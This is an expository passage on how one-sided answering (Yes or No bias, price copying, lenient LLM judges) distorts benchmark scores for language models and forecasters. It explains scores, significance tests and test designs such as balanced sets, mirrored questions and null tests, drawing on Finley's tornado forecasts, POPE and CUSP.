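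Question sets can also lean towards Yes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that researchers often write questions about past periods from news reports, which are mostly about things that happened. Even weak classifiers reached more than 80% accuracy on one such set by using shortcuts in the questions. How researchers select questions can give away answers too. One set contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A No could not have been final until 2036, so the answer had to be Yes.

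In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three leaned towards Yes, with average probabilities 7 to 14 points higher than the share of events that happened. On a set of questions where most events happened, the same lean could have improved their accuracy.

Spiro also reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors and concludes that they work like a single forecaster with some noise. Much of that correlation could come from the outcomes, because each error is the probability minus the outcome, and all three models share the outcome. If 30% of events happen and two forecasters state unrelated random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors will have a correlation of 0.84. The shared lean is better evidence of a common bias than the correlation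 is.

#### Copying the price and betting on no change

ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares language models with expert human forecasters, takes half of its questions from prediction markets. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that the market price was within 0.05 of 0 or 1 for half of these market questions, so traders already considered them nearly settled. Dominus doesn't report what share resolve No, but the base rate is too easy a baseline for such questions anyway. On the leaderboard that allows tools and other aids, forecasters also see the price. Repeating it would score about 71 on the benchmark's index, where always saying 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so the price accounted for nearly all of their apparent skill.

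By August 2026, 442 of 527 entries had scored significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due, and none was clearly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. That price was ten days newer than the one the forecasters saw, so this test is somewhat stricter than comparing the entries with a copy of the price they saw. Some models seem to copy the price they are given. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

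Some one-sided habits can't be detected by counting Yes and No answers. Someone who always bets that nothing will change answers No to whether a human will land on Mars by 2030, but Yes to whether a swimmer will still hold a world record a month later, which is one of the ForecastBench questions that Bastani and colleagues list. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots encourages this habit with the statement that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. The advice is sensible when most things stay the same, but it also lets a forecaster score well without analyzing the question.

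Most of the benefit of leaning toward No disappears when forecasters are compared, on the same questions, with people who already know that most questions resolve No. In early 2026, Metaculus compared a team of the best bots with a team of professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots' average score relative to the professionals was −1.25, with an interval from −4.87 to 2.37, up from −20.03 in the 2025 tournament. The professionals know about the tendency toward No too, so that knowledge alone can't explain how close the bots came.

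### Judges that accept nearly everything

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another. If most of the output is good, a judge that approves everything will agree with human graders most of the time. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured this with 14 models. Each model wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether the feedback from all 14 was valid. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

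Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. With "valid" as the Yes answer, the accuracy formula shows why this could pass for good judgment. A judge exactly at those two limits has a hit rate of 0.96 and a false-alarm rate of 0.75, and its accuracy is

0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25 = 0.907

That sounds respectable, but approving everything would be right 92.5% of the time.

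Choosing a judge by accuracy would also favor the wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback of any judge (53.5%) and accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%), which gives it an accuracy of about 82%.

| | Accuracy if 7.5% is invalid | Accuracy if half is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 92.5% | 50% |
| Accepts 96% of valid, rejects 25% of invalid | 90.7% | 60.5% |
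| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.5% | 68.7% |

The order reverses when half of the feedback is invalid, assuming again that each judge's two rates stay the same.

Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because they shared the same bias. A majority vote of all 14 rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues did better by rejecting any item that at least four judges rejected, which caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. They needed human labels to identify four as the best threshold.

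Leniency varies by model and task. *Judging the Judges* (2024) estimated how often a judge says "correct" when it isn't following the grading criteria. The figure was 99% for Llama 2 70B, 69% for GPT-4 and 19% for JudgeLM-7B, a model made for judging. GPT-4 followed the criteria in 87% of cases, so it would have approved about 9% of wrong answers (69% of the remaining 13%), a far smaller share than most judges approved in the Python study.

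Lenient judges also hide differences between the models they grade. If a share g of a model's output is valid, the share that a judge approves is

g·H + (1 − g)·F

With H = 0.96 and F = 0.75, a model whose output is 80% valid gets 91.8% approval and one whose output is 95% valid gets 95.0%, so a 15-point difference in validity produces a difference of only about 3 points in approval.

Solving the equation for g recovers the true share if the judge's two rates are known. Jain and colleagues estimated the rates of all 14 judges together, using human labels for five of the graded models, and their largest error was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. The method assumes that a judge's rates are the same for every model it grades. If a stronger model makes subtler mistakes, a judge will miss more of them, and the model's corrected share will be too high.

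## Scores and significance tests that discount the base rate

Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884 show that accuracy can mislead in both directions. In the spring of that year, Finley forecast whether conditions favored tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy gives the combined counts:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast "tornado"** | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
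| **Forecast "no tornado"** | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts showed skill, even though they were right 96.6% of the time and never forecasting a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. He forecast a tornado in 55% of the cases where one occurred and in only 2.6% of the cases where none did. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculates that this difference of 0.523 has a standard error of 0.069, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

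Gilbert, the critic who calculated the 98.2%, still found some skill in the forecasts. He scored them at 0.216 on his own measure, which subtracts the hits expected by chance and is zero for forecasts with no skill.

### Scores from the two-by-two table

The gap between the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F is the Peirce score, which the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed later in 1884. Peirce imagined a forecaster who is infallible for a share i of the cases and guesses the rest, saying "tornado" at some fixed rate r whatever the weather. That forecaster's rates are

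H = i + (1 − i)r

F = (1 − i)r

Subtracting one from the other leaves i. Finley's record therefore matches that of someone who knew the answer 52% of the time and guessed the rest of the time. Later researchers reinvented the score at least twice, so it is also called Kuipers's performance index and the true skill statistic.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on true and false cases, equals (1 + Peirce score)/2. It therefore ranks forecasters in the same order as the Peirce score, and a balanced accuracy of 0.5 means no skill.

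The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between forecasts and outcomes when both are coded 0 or 1. With b for the base rate and q for the share of Yes forecasts, it is

Matthews correlation = Peirce score × √[b(1 − b) / (q(1 − q))]

The Matthews correlation always has the same sign as the Peirce score, and the two are equal if the forecaster says Yes exactly as often as the event happens. For a forecaster who gives only one answer, the Peirce score is zero and the Matthews correlation is undefined.

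Skill against the best constant forecast compares accuracy A with A₀, the accuracy of always giving the more common answer:

skill = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Stephenson tests how such scores respond to randomly discarding tornado forecasts. Suppose Finley had flipped a coin after each tornado forecast and kept it only if the coin landed heads. He would have discarded about half of the warnings without adding any information.

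| Score | Finley's forecasts | After the coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 97.4% |
| Peirce score | 0.523 | 0.261 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.761 | 0.631 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.377 | 0.261 |
| Skill against the best constant forecast | −0.86 | −0.45 |

Accuracy and the skill score based on it both improve, because they reward moving towards the common answer. The other three scores fall.

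### When the scores disagree

Finley's forecasts have clearly positive Peirce and Matthews scores but a strongly negative skill against the constant forecast, because that comparison counts every mistake equally. His 100 warnings caught 28 tornadoes that a constant forecast of no tornado would have missed, but they also produced 72 false alarms. They were an improvement if catching a tornado was worth more than avoiding about 2.6 false alarms, which seems likely. The constant forecast is a much more relevant benchmark for a share trader who gains and loses similar amounts either way.

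The Peirce and Matthews scores can differ widely in size when the event is rare. If Finley had raised twice as many false alarms, 144 instead of 72, the Peirce score would have dropped only from 0.523 to 0.497, because 72 extra errors are few among 2,752 cases without a tornado. The Matthews correlation would have dropped from 0.377 to 0.277. Someone deciding whether to act on a warning would also notice the change, since the share of warnings followed by a tornado would have fallen from 28% to 16%. Stephenson considers the Peirce score's insensitivity to false alarms a weakness.

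The odds ratio, which is the product of the two correct counts divided by the product of the two wrong ones, is 45 for Finley's forecasts. This means the odds of a "tornado" forecast were 45 times as high when there was a tornado as when there was none. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a web page on forecast scores, mistakenly explains the ratio as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit instead of a false alarm, when those odds were actually 28 to 72.

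Some forecasts pass both kinds of comparison even when the base rate is uneven. The one-hour test in *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026) contained 939 rises and 1,602 falls, so always predicting a fall would have been right 63% of the time. The paper's models beat that rule at every horizon, and their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.626 to 0.721, equivalent to Peirce scores of 0.25 to 0.44.

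### Testing for a link between forecasts and outcomes

A positive score can still be luck. The test that Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, developed for forecasts of direction compares accuracy with what a forecaster would achieve if the forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes. If a share b of prices rise and the model says "up" in a share q of cases, a rise and an "up" would coincide by chance in b·q of the cases, and a fall and a "down" in (1 − b)(1 − q). The expected accuracy is therefore

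A* = b·q + (1 − b)(1 − q)

The excess over this figure, A − A*, equals 2b(1 − b) times the Peirce score, so it is zero exactly when the Peirce score is. Dividing the excess by its standard error gives

z ≈ (A − A*) / [2√(b(1 − b)q(1 − q)/n)]

where n is the number of cases. If there is no link, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in about 5% of large samples. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables*, show that z is almost exactly √n times the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which is the Matthews correlation. Like that correlation, it is undefined for a model that always says "up".

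The mathematician M. H. Doolittle had made a similar comparison in 1888, dividing A − A* by 1 − A*. Finley's forecasts scored 0.355. Doolittle did not recommend this ratio, because it still averages success at two very different tasks, forecasting tornadoes and forecasting their absence. Removing chance from such an average, he wrote, "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". Meteorologists now call this ratio the Heidke skill score.

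Henriksson and Merton published an exact version of the test for market timers in 1981. They treat forecasts as worthless if the share of rises called correctly and the share of falls called correctly add up to one, which is the same as a Peirce score of zero. Their method needs no normal approximation, so it suits small samples. Suppose prices rise in 12 of 20 months and fall in the other eight, and a forecaster predicts a fall six times and is right five times. There are 38,760 ways to choose six months out of 20, and 700 of them include at least five of the eight falling months. The chance of doing this well by luck is therefore 700/38,760, or 1.8%.

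Henriksson and Merton count only unusually good results as evidence, arguing that a forecaster with real information would notice if it were consistently wrong. That argument is weaker for language models, which usually don't see their own record. Some of the models that Laubrock asked to detect AI-written text were reliably wrong. For a language model, it is safer to treat a strongly negative z as a finding too.

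The Pesaran–Timmermann test checks only whether forecasts and outcomes are related. McNemar's test, which Cheung used for the time-series model TimesFM, checks whether a model is more accurate than a rival, using only the cases on which the two disagree. Finley disagreed with the "never a tornado" rule 100 times and was right on 28 of them, so McNemar's z is (28 − 72)/√100, or −4.4. His forecasts were significantly related to whether tornadoes occurred, but they were also significantly less accurate than the rule.

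### Claude Haiku 4.5 on candlestick charts

Hu and colleagues published each model's four counts on the April 2026 candlestick benchmark but did not apply this test, so the Peirce scores, expected accuracies and z values below are calculated from their table.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 51.5% of its 4,775 Chinese share charts, slightly less than the 52.0% from always answering "down". Prices rose in 48.0% of cases and the model said "up" in 26.6%, so with no link its expected accuracy would be

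0.480 × 0.266 + 0.520 × 0.734 = 0.509

The model exceeded this by half a percentage point, with a standard error of 0.64 points, so z is about 0.8. Chance alone would produce a z at least this far from zero in about two tests out of five. The Peirce score is 0.011.

Hu and colleagues' own bias index, which is −0.43 for this model, simplifies to 2(q − b). It depends only on how many "up" calls the model made and how many prices rose, so it doesn't measure whether the model made those calls on the charts that rose. If half of the prices rise, a forecaster who is always right and one who is always wrong both score zero.

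Hu and colleagues suggest combining models with opposite biases. That could bring the index close to zero, but if neither model can tell rises from falls, cancelling their biases would not make the combination able to.

The prompt may partly explain the lean. It included both "STRICTLY NO bias" and "No default positive bias", and the second instruction mentions only one direction. But GPT-5 mini received the same prompt and predicted rises slightly too often, so the instruction did not affect every model in the same way.

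### Three thousand cases from eleven dates

Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks much better. It made 580 hits, 471 false alarms, 1,051 misses and 1,170 correct negatives, for an accuracy of 53.5%. The Peirce score is 0.069 and z is 4.2. At face value, a z this far from zero would occur by chance less than once in 30,000 tests.

That calculation treats the 3,272 cases as independent, but they come from only about eleven dates. Hu and colleagues report that Sonnet's predictions correlated significantly with returns on 54.5% of dates by one measure and 63.6% by another, which match 6/11 and 7/11. Eleven dates also fit the number of cases, at about 297 shares per date from a pool of 300. The same reasoning gives 16 dates for Haiku.

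On about a third of the trading days in Hu and colleagues' data, more than 70% of shares moved in the same direction. If a model happens to predict mostly rises on a date when the whole market then rises, it gets hundreds of correct answers from one lucky guess.

Slight dependence between shares is enough to remove the result's statistical significance. The earlier formula for repeated runs, which divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)r, also works for m shares on the same date, where r is the correlation between two shares' contributions to the score. With 297 shares per date, an r of just 0.012 would lower Sonnet's z from 4.2 to 1.96, the usual 5% threshold.

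#### Clustered intervals

A clustered interval treats each date as one observation. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the per-date scores divided by the square root of the number of dates. With only eleven dates, the 95% interval extends 2.23 standard errors each way instead of 1.96.

Hu and colleagues don't report their up-and-down counts by date, but they do publish a related score, the information coefficient, which is the correlation between predicted and actual returns across all the shares on one date. For Sonnet's predictions of 30-day returns, the coefficient averaged 0.042, and that average divided by the standard deviation was 0.258. This implies a standard deviation of 0.163 and, over eleven dates, a standard error of 0.049. The 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.15, so these results are compatible with modest skill, no skill or slightly harmful predictions.

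Adding more shares would not narrow the interval much. If the average and standard deviation stayed the same, the average would reach two standard errors above zero after about 60 dates. At one date every 30 trading days, that is more than seven years of data.

#### Permutation within dates

A permutation test within dates can show whether a model picks the right shares or only guesses the direction of the market. The test keeps the number of "up" calls on each date but reassigns them at random among that date's shares, then recalculates the score. This is repeated a few thousand times. If the real score is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the model's choice of shares was better than random.

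Suppose a model predicts whether each of 100 shares will rise or fall on two dates. On the first date 80 shares rise, and the model says "up" for 80 chosen at random. On the second 20 rise, and it says "up" for 20 chosen at random. Its expected totals are 68 hits in 100 rises and 32 false alarms in 100 falls, which give a Peirce score of 0.36 and a naive z of 5.1. Shuffling the calls within each date would produce scores that also center on 0.36, so the model's apparent skill comes entirely from two guesses about the market.

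Permutation within dates can still mislead because it treats shares on the same date as interchangeable, although some, such as bank shares, tend to move together. For example, Haiku's predictions correlated significantly with returns on 13 of 16 dates, yet the average correlation was −0.010, so the significant correlations must have been positive on some dates and negative on others. One likely explanation is that the model prefers a certain type of share, which does well in some months and badly in others. Testing whether skill lasts beyond a single month therefore also requires comparing results across dates.

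### Overlapping windows

Forecasts for the same stock can also depend on each other over time. If a researcher asks for a 30-day return every day, neighboring outcomes share 29 of their 30 days, so one sharp fall can determine dozens of outcomes. The model's forecasts also repeat, because today's chart looks almost the same as yesterday's.

Pesaran and Timmermann simulated outcomes that persisted strongly from one period to the next, and forecasts unrelated to them. A test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so in around 20% to 30% of the simulations. More data did not solve the problem.

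Their remedy is to regress the outcome on the forecast, which gives nearly the same z as the original test and allows corrections to be applied. One correction, the Newey–West method, widens the standard error to account for errors that persist over time. In smaller samples, such corrections still gave false alarms 10% to 15% of the time. Adding earlier outcomes and forecasts to the regression brought the rate close to 5%, except with only 20 periods, when it was nearer 10%.

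A simpler solution is to avoid the overlap. Hu and colleagues spaced their charts 30 days apart to match the 30-day forecast. Cheung also used separate windows, but at a horizon of 128 trading days this left very few informative cases. In two of the three S&P 500 test periods, the model and the always-up rule disagreed only five times. McNemar's test could not have reached the 5% level in those periods even if the model had been right all five times, because a fair coin would give such a one-sided result, in one direction or the other, 6.25% of the time.

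### Correcting for many comparisons

A study that tests many models will find some significant results by luck. With nine independent tests at the 5% level and no skill anywhere, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 5% by the number of tests, so each result needs a p-value below 0.56%. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no skill.)

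Cheung used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. The method sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one no larger than 5% × k/m, where k is its position in the list. That result and all those before it count as significant. After this correction, fine-tuning TimesFM still significantly reduced its price errors in 12 of 21 comparisons on S&P 500 shares that it had not seen in training, but showed no such benefit for direction.

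A correction cannot fix p-values that were already wrong. The next table covers all nine combinations of model and market in the candlestick benchmark. The last column is the average information coefficient divided by its standard error across dates, calculated from the published ratios.

| Model and market | Accuracy | Best constant answer | Peirce score | Naive z | t across dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
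| Claude Haiku 4.5, China | 51.5% | 52.0% | 0.011 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, China | 53.5% | 50.2% | 0.069 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, China | 51.2% | 52.0% | 0.021 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, China | 52.4% | 52.0% | 0.043 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o, China | 49.4% | 52.0% | −0.017 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 mini, China | 49.6% | 52.0% | −0.006 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Qwen, China | 52.3% | 56.3% | 0.030 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
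| Gemini 2.5 Flash, US | 51.4% | 53.7% | 0.013 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, US | 51.3% | 53.5% | 0.017 | 1.6 | 3.3 |

With the naive z, the results for Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Chinese shares remain significant under either correction for multiple testing, but not when dates are the unit of analysis.

Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the opposite pattern on US shares. It was less accurate than always answering "up", and its naive z is unremarkable, but it ranked shares fairly consistently across 17 dates. The p-value for the ranking is about 0.5%, which is just significant after both corrections. The two columns differ because the information coefficient measures how well the model predicts which shares will do better than others, even if they all rise.

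That result is not robust. With rank correlations, which depend less on extreme returns, t falls to 2.9 and is no longer significant under either correction. The forecast horizon is also uncertain, because Hu and colleagues describe Sonnet's figures from the same table as results for 5-day returns in their text. The model may also have memorized some of the outcomes, since Google released it after the test period of 2023 and 2024, and each chart showed the share's symbol and date. Repeating the test on US charts from after the model's release would largely rule out memorization and provide new dates.

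## Test sets on which one-sided answering earns nothing

The scores in the previous section correct for one-sided answering after a test. Researchers can also design the test so that a model gains nothing by favoring one answer. Four designs do this, and each can fail differently.

| Design | What it rules out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Balanced set:** half of the correct answers are Yes | High accuracy from always giving one answer | Clues other than the evidence may still predict the answer |
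| **Mirrored questions:** each question has a version with the opposite correct answer | Credit for giving both versions the same answer | The altered version may be harder, or its official answer may be wrong |
| **Swapped options:** the model sees the options in different orders | A liking for one position passing for knowledge | A liking for what an option means, such as "up", remains |
| **Null test:** the outcome is independent of the input | Confidence that the input can't justify | A model that says 50% to everything passes |

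### Balanced sets and POPE

POPE (Li et al., 2023) tests whether vision-language models report objects that aren't there. A model sees a photograph and answers questions such as "Is there a refrigerator in the image?" *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) describes three sets of 3,000 questions, with Yes the right answer to half of each set. The sets differ in how they choose the absent objects. The random set draws them from a list of object types, the popular set uses objects that are common across the whole photo collection, and the adversarial set uses objects that usually appear alongside those in the picture, such as skis in a snowboarding scene.

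If the absent objects were chosen at random, a model could often guess the answer from how common the object is. Suppose half of the questions concern common objects, which are present 80% of the time, and the other half concern rare ones, which are present 20% of the time. Yes and No are each correct for half of the questions, but a program that never sees the pictures can score 80% by answering Yes for common objects and No for rare ones.

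Jayakumar and Thilak tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that many studies of this problem use, on all three sets. Its hit rate was between 78% and 79% on each set, but its false-alarm rate rose from 2.9% on the random set to 7.5% on the popular set and 12.1% on the adversarial set. A general bias toward answering "Yes" would have affected all three sets alike, so the increase must come from the objects asked about. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) likewise found that the share of Yes answers generally rises from the random to the adversarial set.

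POPE's usual score, F1, gives back some of what balance takes away. It is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

On a balanced set, always answering Yes gets an F1 score of 0.667 and always answering No gets 0, although both are equally uninformative.

The program that reads a model's answers can itself create a bias toward Yes or No. LLaVA-1.5-7B always began its replies with "Yes" or "No" preceded by a space, and its vocabulary has separate tokens for the words with and without the space. Jayakumar and Thilak compared a scoring rule that covers the tokens with a space to one that looks only at lowercase "yes" and "no" without a space, which the model never produced. On the adversarial set, the faulty rule raised the share of Yes answers from 45% to 76%. Accuracy, calculated from their counts, fell from 83% to 70%, but F1 fell only from 0.822 to 0.761. None of the six papers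 they surveyed stated how it read the answers.

Attempts to reduce a Yes bias can overcorrect. *CAST* (2026) proposes changing how LLaVA-1.5-7B attends to images and reports the model's counts on the popular set.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of Yes answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 90.7% | 18.3% | 54.5% | 86.2% |
| After the change | 85.1% | 8.0% | 46.6% | 88.6% |

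The paper presents this as a substantial reduction in Yes bias. In signal detection theory terms, the criterion moved from −0.21 to +0.18, so the model went from leaning toward Yes to leaning toward No by nearly as much. Sensitivity (d′) rose from 2.23 to 2.45, which suggests that the change also made the model slightly better at telling present objects from absent ones.

Jayakumar and Thilak compressed the same model to fit a small graphics card, and their copy answered Yes to only 43% of the popular set before any correction. Differences in precision, prompt or scoring could explain why this is lower than the 54.5% in *CAST*. Whether this model has a Yes bias on POPE depends on the setup.

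### Pairs with opposite answers

On other tests, the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, shows a clear bias toward Yes. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) used six benchmarks made of paired prompts. The two prompts in a pair differ slightly in the picture or the wording, so that the right answer is Yes for one and No for the other. On three of the benchmarks, the model answered Yes more than 90% of the time, although Yes was the right answer for close to 50% of the prompts.

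Paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which both answers are right, exposes one-sided answering. Always answering Yes gives 50% ordinary accuracy but 0% paired accuracy. A model that ignores the input and says Yes with probability q gets both answers right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. A strong lean towards Yes limits paired accuracy even for a model that uses the input, because every correct pair needs a No. If 90% of all answers are Yes, at most 20% of the pairs can be right.

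That ceiling makes improvements in paired accuracy hard to interpret. Suppose a model has a d′ of 1 and says Yes about 90% of the time. Its hit rate is 97% and its false-alarm rate is 82%, so if its two answers are independent, it gets 18% of pairs right. With a neutral criterion and the same d′, it would get 48% right. Chan and colleagues more than doubled paired accuracy on one benchmark by shifting attention from the text before the image to the image and the question. (Attention determines how strongly each part of the input influences the model's next word.) Their change clearly reduced the bias, and that alone could produce a gain of that size without better vision.

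The same doubt applies to *VaPR* (2025), which retrained several models on pairs of good and bad answers. On NaturalBench, a benchmark with paired images and questions, the original versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favored Yes, while the retrained versions tended to favor No. The paper attributes this change to better perception and reasoning. But better perception should move the share of Yes answers towards the correct share, so it can't by itself explain a shift past that point.

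Editing the picture is a particularly direct way to make a pair. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) introduces POPEv2, which includes such edited pictures and reports separately how often models correctly answer No. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asks models to count things in edited pictures instead of answering Yes or No. A bias toward Yes doesn't help with these questions, and the usual number is wrong because of the edit.

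Mirroring by wording is less dependable, because a model may misread a negation. Some models' results on FLIPACT's reversed wordings were mixed or unusable.

### Swapping the options

The order of the options can decide a model's answer, as it did for one of the models in Laubrock's authorship test. Jayakumar and Thilak mention earlier work that found this effect in models that judge other models' answers. The remedy is to ask each question with the options in every order, or at least to shuffle them.

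Suppose a model gives "rise" an 80% probability when it is listed first and 40% when it is listed second. The log odds are 1.39 and −0.41. If being listed first adds a fixed amount to an option's log odds, averaging the two values removes the effect of position and gives 0.49, which corresponds to a probability of 62%. Half the difference between the two values, 0.90, is the effect of position.

Averaging over both orders can also hide position bias. If a model always gives the first option 90%, each option averages 50%, which looks like reasonable uncertainty about a difficult question. Researchers therefore need to report how often the answer changes with the order as well as the average. Shuffling the options once per question takes less compute and stops position bias from raising the expected score, but it can't show which answers depended on position.

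### CUSP and its altered advances

CUSP, a forecasting benchmark from May 2026, applies mirroring to questions about scientific progress. Wu, Lu and colleagues (*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, 2026) turned 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026 into several kinds of question. A typical original asks whether a method will achieve a stated result by a given month, and its answer is Yes, while the altered version changes a detail, such as a threshold, and has the official answer No. One original asks about a thin film that blocks about 70 decibels of electromagnetic interference at one thickness and about 80 at another, and the altered version raises those figures to 75 and 85.

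A language model wrote the questions, and another model checked them against the abstracts of the published papers. This left 2,755 original questions and 3,656 altered ones, so some advances have only one version of the question.

Llama 3.3 got 93.2% of the original questions right but only 9.2% of the altered ones. It answered Yes to about nine in ten questions of either kind, so its score on the originals alone could be mistaken for excellent forecasting. GPT-5.4 got 63.5% of the originals and 39.7% of the altered questions right.

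Wu and colleagues combine the two kinds of question into a merged accuracy, which they describe as corrected for directional bias, with chance at 50%. Their reported figures pool all the questions, though, and 57% of those are altered:

merged accuracy = 0.43 × accuracy on originals + 0.57 × accuracy on altered questions

Always answering No would score 57.0% and always answering Yes would score 43.0%, so the merged score still favors No. Giving the two kinds equal weight removes the advantage.

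| | Originals | Altered | Merged | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 76.6% | 51.9% | 47.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.6% | 77.6% | 51.8% | 47.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6% | 70.0% | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5% | 39.7% | 49.9% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.7% | 49.2% | 48.1% | 48.0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 93.2% | 9.2% | 45.3% | 51.2% |
| Always No | 0% | 100% | 57.0% | 50% |

Llama 3.3 ranks last on merged accuracy but second with equal weights, at about 0.51, just behind GPT-5.4 at about 0.52. The three models that lean towards No lose their lead with equal weights. The paper reports the equal-weight figures in a supplementary table but uses the merged ones in its main results. All six models score near 0.50 on both measures, so equal weighting changes the paper's ranking but not its conclusion that they all performed near chance.

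Their confidence did not reflect this. Wu and colleagues report an ECE between 0.16 and 0.31 on these questions. Llama 3.3 was the worst calibrated, with a mean confidence of 76% and a merged accuracy of 45%.

#### Is an altered question as hard as its original?

Comparing original and altered questions is fair only if they differ in nothing but their answers, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

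Some pairs require more precision than forecasting allows. Before the film existed, even an expert could hardly have known that it would block 70 decibels and not 75. An expert who gave the two results chances of 10% and 8% would sensibly answer No to both questions and score 50% on the pair, so a near-chance score on such pairs is weak evidence of poor forecasting. The probabilities would be more informative than the answers. Any method that reaches 75 decibels also reaches 70, so whatever the official answer is, a model's probabilities are inconsistent if the altered question gets the higher one.

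Other alterations make the claim less specific. One original question asks whether a method will show that certain opioid-like compounds strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without adding to the drugs' effects on breathing and the heart. The altered version asks only for a compound with the same chemical preference that doesn't strengthen pain relief. GPT-5.4 answered No to the original, partly because the claim was so narrow, and Yes to the altered version. Both answers count as wrong, but the reasoning is sensible. If many pairs are like this, they may explain why four of the six models said Yes slightly more often to altered questions than to originals.

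The official answer of No is also uncertain in some cases. It means that one paper's abstract doesn't support the altered claim, which is weaker than showing that nobody has achieved the result. For example, one altered question adds a particle size below 2 nanometers to a finding about metal catalysts. The abstract gives no particle sizes, so it doesn't show whether the finding holds for particles that small.

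Wu and colleagues found that the altered questions remain difficult even when a model can search the web for the paper. With unrestricted search, GPT-5.4 got 95.6% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 59.9% of the yes-or-no questions. Its overconfidence disappeared on the original questions but rose to about 51 points on the altered questions, from 34 points for advances made before the model's training data ended and 21 points for later ones. The model seems to have found the relevant papers but missed the altered details, as in examples Wu and colleagues give, although some of its "errors" could be faults in the official answers.

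On 100 advances in AI, people answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o with the same background material, so at least some of the questions are answerable. However, many of the advances had already happened when people took part, and participants may have known about some of them despite being told to skip any they recognized.

#### Dates that are too late

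CUSP also has models predict when each advance will become public. All six models gave dates that were too late on average. The median error ranged from 4 months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o.

Part of this lateness may come from how the benchmark selects its advances. Suppose a forecaster in January 2024 considers 1,000 possible advances, each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. A fair central estimate for each is five years. About 225 will arrive by March 2026, after an average of just over a year. On a test of only those 225, the forecaster's fair estimates will look almost four years too late on average. The date questions that count towards CUSP's scores are all about advances that had happened by March 2026, so those scores can't distinguish undue pessimism from this effect.

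Questions set in advance avoid the problem, and CUSP includes some, though they don't count towards its accuracy scores. One was about OSWorld-Verified, a test of models that operate a computer, on which the best score in April 2026 was 79.6%. The models were asked when the best score would reach 83%. It did so in May 2026, and all the models had predicted later dates. This result supports a real late bias, but it comes from a single question.

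The date score also rewards a model for repeatedly predicting similar dates if they happen to fall near the average true date. The score equals e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months. Llama 3.3 scored highest, at 0.50, and many of its predictions clustered around the middle of 2025, a few months after the average true date. Always giving the average date of the test's advances would have scored between 0.58 and 0.86, depending on the model's training cutoff, although no forecaster could have known that average beforehand.

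### When 50% is the only right answer

A null test removes the link between input and outcome. The simplest version for POPE withholds the picture. Half of the correct answers are still Yes, so favoring either answer does not improve accuracy, but *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* found a high share of Yes answers without visual input. The bias therefore comes at least partly from the language side of the model.

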